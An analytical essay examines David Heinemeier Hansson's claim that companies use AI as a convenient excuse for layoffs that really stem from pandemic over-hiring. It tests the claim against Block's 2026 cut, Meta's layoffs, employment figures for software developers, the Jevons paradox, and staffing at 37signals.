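Hansson thought big companies were overstaffed long before AI could write code, so he doubts some of the executives who now attribute layoffs to AI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast on 26 August 2026, Fridman remarked that AI could replace a lot of office work. Hansson answered that some of the current layoffs came from excess staff, not from AI. He said companies had over-hired during the pandemic, and "now AI is a convenient excuse to slim down".

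He limited this claim to "some of the layoffs", named no company and gave no figures. He immediately added that AI would expose some roles as a poor use of people's time, so quoting him only up to the word "excuse" leaves out half of his view.

Hansson also conflated two complaints, that many jobs are pointless and that companies over-hired during the pandemic. Just before, he had cited David Graeber's *Bullshit Jobs* and recalled a British poll in which 30-some percent of workers said it would make no difference if they stopped going to work. He took this to mean that a third of them thought their jobs were fake. But a telemarketer may think the job is worthless to humanity while the employer makes good money from it. And if a third of jobs were already pointless in the early 2010s, pandemic hiring didn't create them. The poll is at most evidence of general bloat, and it doesn't show whether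 companies over-hired from 2020 to 2022.

### Others who make the argument

Fried had raised the same possibility more cautiously a few months earlier. In the second part of 37signals' *AI Revisited*, from early 2026, he said that most companies have too many people, though he didn't mention the pandemic. He called layoffs an easy response when a public company's numbers disappoint Wall Street. The AI explanation "might be true, but it also just might be an excuse", and he didn't know which. He also thought many teams, such as a team of 12 working on something fairly small, should have been more productive before AI came along.

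Some investors have been much blunter. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for layoffs, and that others, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "AI washing". The Executive Brief's *Joe Lonsdale says layoffs blamed on “AI productivity” are cover* reports that Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, called such layoffs a cover for bad hiring, and that Andreessen endorsed the message. An employee of Elon Musk's xAI added that blaming AI looks better for executives than admitting they had let the company grow badly.

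Investors see inside many companies, which gives their opinion some weight. But many of them also own stakes in AI firms, and Altman runs one. Blaming AI for mass layoffs could turn the public against their business, so they have a reason to prefer the over-hiring explanation.

### Four premises

In full, the argument has four premises:

1. The company hired more people than its work needed.
2. The layoff removes that excess.
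3. AI could not yet do the dismissed workers' jobs.
4. Executives gain by naming AI as the reason.

Hansson stated the first and implied the second and fourth. He said AI didn't cause these layoffs, but he didn't say it couldn't do the work.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-hiring | Staff grew much faster than customers, products or profit | Staff and business grew together |
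| Removing the excess | The cuts fall on teams that grew in 2020 to 2022, and output holds up without new tools | The cuts fall on teams that never grew, or go well below the earlier staffing level |
| AI not ready | The company rehires, uses contractors or lets work slip | The remaining staff do the same work with AI, and records show how |
| Gain from naming AI | Investors reward cuts that executives attribute to AI more than similar cuts with another explanation | Investors treat both alike, or punish the AI explanation |

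The fourth premise shows only that executives have a motive. An executive who profits from a statement may still be telling the truth, so the argument also depends on the other three premises.

The second and third premises are also slightly in tension. If the dismissed workers were surplus, nobody has to do their jobs and it hardly matters whether AI can. The newsletter article *What's Really Behind The So-Called "AI Layoffs"?* reports that 55% of employers say they regret layoffs they made because of AI. That is good evidence that AI wasn't ready, but it doesn't support the claim of over-hiring, since a company wouldn't miss people it never needed. Many of those employers seem to have made a third kind of layoff, in which they believed in AI and acted too soon.

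### Block's cut in February 2026

Block, the payments company that Jack Dorsey runs, cut about 40% of its staff in February 2026. Dorsey said AI had made a much smaller company possible. Tunguz (2026), in *Could you operate your company with half the people?*, quotes a memo in which Dorsey predicts that most companies will come to the same conclusion within a year. Dorsey wanted to "get there honestly & on our own terms".

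Block's headcounts make it easy to believe that the company over-hired. As Feng wrote in *AI Was the Excuse for 4,000 Layoffs. Software Engineer Hiring Rose 11%*, Block had 3,800 employees at the end of 2019, more than 10,000 before the cut and fewer than 6,000 after it. Growth alone doesn't prove over-hiring, because a company with many more customers may need many more staff. But according to The Executive Brief, Dorsey, the chief executive, replied to the accusation of over-hiring by saying that it was true but "misses all the complexity".

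It is less certain that the cut removed that excess. By Feng's figures, Block added roughly 6,200 people after 2019 and then dismissed about 4,000, nearly two-thirds of the increase. It still has over 50% more people than in 2019. The totals would be the same if AI had driven the cut. It would help to know which teams lost people and when those teams had grown.

The timing of Block's layoffs also needs explaining, because other technology companies corrected their over-hiring years earlier and said so. In 2022 Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, announced about 1,000 job cuts and wrote that Stripe had "overhired for the world we're in", as Sherwood News reported. Meta, the owner of Facebook, laid off around 11,000 people that November and another 10,000 the following March. Fortune (2023) quotes its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling employees that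 there were "probably a bunch of people at the company who shouldn't be here". If Block's problem was also pandemic hiring, it kept much of the excess staff until 2026. Dorsey may have put off an embarrassing decision until AI offered a better reason for it, or the new models may really have changed what he thought a small staff could do, and the timing is consistent with both.

There is the least evidence on the third premise. Coding agents had become good only three months before, and many still needed close supervision. That same month, 37signals tried letting designers build Basecamp features, and the experiment failed. In April Hansson told The Pragmatic Engineer that, outside a small bubble, "most companies in the world are just not doing it", meaning using AI on anything like the scale of the leading firms. An ordinary company that blamed AI for layoffs that spring would have needed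 to justify the claim.

But Block isn't an ordinary company, and AI can eliminate a job without doing all of it. If agents let each programmer do twice as much, half as many can handle the old workload. To refute an executive who claims this, critics would have to show that the remaining staff can't keep up even with AI, not just that AI can't do a dismissed worker's job.

Block's shares jumped 24% on the news, which seems to support the fourth premise, but investors had a simpler reason to be pleased. At a hypothetical $200,000 per employee, cutting 4,000 people would save Block $800 million a year, whatever the memo's explanation. Meta's shares also soared in 2023, when Zuckerberg was talking about a "year of efficiency". Measuring the value of the AI explanation would require comparing cuts of similar size with and without it. *What's Really Behind The So-Called "AI Layoffs"?* argues that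 investors used to love the label and are now more likely to punish it, which would make the fourth premise true only for a while.

The Block case therefore supports the first premise well and the second in part. Investors welcomed the cut, but it is unclear whether they welcomed the AI explanation or whether AI could make up for the lost staff. This doesn't establish that AI was a cover story, because Dorsey could have known he had over-hired and still believed that the new models allowed a deeper cut than Block would otherwise have risked.

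### What the employment figures show

The best-known figure on AI and programmers' jobs comes from Stanford researchers. Collie (2026), who runs a consulting firm, cites them as finding that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen 20% since late 2022. This is a large drop for one age group, and people on both sides of the debate over whether AI is a cover story for layoffs can use it.

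Late 2022 is an awkward starting point because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the same month Meta laid off 11,000 people. When companies stop hiring for any reason, the youngest workers suffer first because they are the ones looking for a first job, so the percentage alone can't separate the effect of AI from the end of the hiring boom. A comparison of younger and older developers within the same companies would be better evidence. The arrival of good coding agents, Hansson's own turning point, can't explain most of the drop either, because it came three years after the drop began.

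Meta's latest cuts are harder to blame on over-hiring during the pandemic. Collie writes that in April 2026 Meta announced 8,000 layoffs and cancelled 6,000 open positions, many of them for software engineers. Jon Chu of Khosla Ventures, an investment firm, had named Meta as a clear example of a company using AI as an excuse for layoffs, along with Block's payments business, Square. But Meta had already laid off about 21,000 people in 2022 and 2023. Anyone who blames pandemic over-hiring for the new round has to explain why two earlier rounds didn't fix it, or show that Meta over-hired again afterwards.

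Collie's own 50-person firm, by contrast, hired its first full-stack developer, who can build every part of a web application, in January and another in April, and will probably hire a third this year. Cheaper software could create jobs this way, at companies that never employed a programmer before. Replacing the positions that Meta cancelled would take 2,000 firms making three such hires each. That is possible, since there are a great many small firms, but Collie gives only one example.

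Feng's headline figure, an 11% rise in hiring of software engineers, doesn't contradict the Stanford finding, because hiring counts only people who start jobs, while employment counts everyone who has one. Companies can increase their hiring of experienced engineers while the number of young ones falls. Hansson told Fridman in August that the employment statistics were "fuzzy" and that some showed more openings, which is a fair description.

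### Peak programmer

Hansson made his forecast about jobs in the Pragmatic Engineer interview of 8 April 2026, more than four months before he spoke of a convenient excuse. In the interview he discussed what would happen to programmers' bargaining power and said nothing about companies using AI to disguise layoffs.

He argues that programmers used to be the constraint on how much software a company could produce. A product manager might decide on a feature in an afternoon and then wait four weeks for expensive programmers to build it. Programmers therefore "could command the salaries that flow to the constraint". Once agents write most of the code, in his view, the scarce skill becomes deciding what to build and for whom, and companies will pay more for that skill and less for the ability to write code.

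This led him to bet that the world had seen "peak programmer". He expected the same amount of work to take fewer trained programmers, by which he meant people who had studied programming at university or spent years getting good at it. He didn't claim that agents could already work alone, and he had never put unreviewed vibe-coded work into a major code base. He also thought that really good programmers were more valuable than ever.

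The usual objection is the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper power. In the same way, cheaper software could raise the demand for software so much that programmers keep their jobs. Hansson agreed that the world would produce far more software, but he did not agree that this would "bail out" every programmer.

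Suppose AI lets each programmer produce five times as much. If customers then want three times as much software, a company that employed 100 programmers needs only 60. The number of jobs rises only if demand grows more than fivefold, which is what the objection requires. Both sides can accept that demand will grow and disagree only about whether it will grow faster than productivity.

Hansson thinks cheaper software often won't lead companies to build more of it, because many treat software as a cost centre, an expense they want to keep down. An insurer may need one working claims system and have no use for five. If it can get that system for a tenth of the price, it will keep the savings. He guessed that most of the world's software development is of this kind but gave no figures, and much of his forecast depends on this guess.

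By August he sounded less sure. He told Fridman that there was a great argument for needing "far more builders", and gave the example of cash machines. They made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. He then gave farm labourers and the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed weaving machines, as counterexamples. He thought the Luddites were the closer parallel to programmers, since they were skilled workers who liked their work and had good conditions. His Rails World forecast in September was about handwritten code, not the number of people who make software.

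These statements are compatible if "builders" and "programmers" are different people. A designer who directs agents is a builder, and so is Collie's new developer. But Hansson doesn't say how many trained programmers will become builders, which matters more to a programmer who needs an income than the total number of builders.

### Seniors, juniors and the team at 37signals

In April Hansson also said that the benefits of AI were going mostly to senior programmers, because they can run several agents at once and can judge whether the work is safe to release to millions of users, which juniors often can't. He cited outages at Amazon, after which, he said, the company barred junior programmers from releasing agent-written code without review.

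He added a second, less obvious reason. If agents make a senior ten times as productive, each hour the senior spends teaching a junior takes away ten times as much work. The agent also follows corrections faster than the junior does. Hansson said it wasn't clear what this would lead to. If employers act on this calculation alone, they will stop training juniors, and some years later the industry will be short of seniors, unless agents have learned to do the seniors' job too. Hansson expects that they will, which would make the seniors' advantage temporary.

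Hansson's own company shows why cheaper programming may not lead to more hiring. In April, 37signals had about 60 people, including about 20 programmers, 10 designers, 14 customer support staff and 10 people who ran its servers. Asked whether he would now enlarge the team, Hansson said that the same people could do much more, and "that's also enough". The company had long been profitable enough to hire more programmers, but it didn't have enough good ideas for them to work on.

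The extra capacity went into projects he would never have approved before. One programmer used agents to speed up the fastest 1% of the company's web requests from about four milliseconds to less than half a millisecond. The work took a few days and changed about 2,500 lines of code. In Jevons's terms, 37signals responded to more efficient programming by doing more of it, and still didn't need another programmer.

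It would be unwise to generalise much from this, because Hansson liked small teams decades before agents existed and might well have refused to hire anyway. Recruiting is also unusually difficult at 37signals, which gives the company a strong reason to get more out of its existing staff. He estimated that it had looked at tens of thousands of candidates and employed 100 to 150 programmers, and that only slightly more than half of its hires had worked out. He has had better results with people a colleague already knew.

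### When both claims are true

Executives could have wrongly attributed past layoffs to AI even if it later eliminates jobs on a large scale. For example, a company that needs 100 programmers might hire 140 in 2021. If it dismissed 40 of them in early 2025 and credited AI, the explanation would be false, because it never needed them. If agents then let 60 people do the work of 100, and the company dismissed another 40 in 2027, AI would be the actual reason.

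The two claims conflict in 2026, when companies were cutting old excess and getting capable agents at the same time. In an August interview with Fridman, Hansson said that agents had written all the new code in his operating system and that some current layoffs weren't about AI. He can consistently say the layoffs weren't about AI if the company barely uses the tools or the staff had nothing useful to do. That is much harder to say of a company that uses agents as he does and dismisses programmers, because by his own reasoning in April it has a genuine reason to employ fewer of them.

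If over-hiring caused the layoffs, the employer has no reason to fill those jobs again. If Hansson is also right about peak programmer, other employers will need fewer people too. His remark about excuses may therefore offer programmers little reassurance, even though it suggests that AI didn't take their colleagues' jobs.
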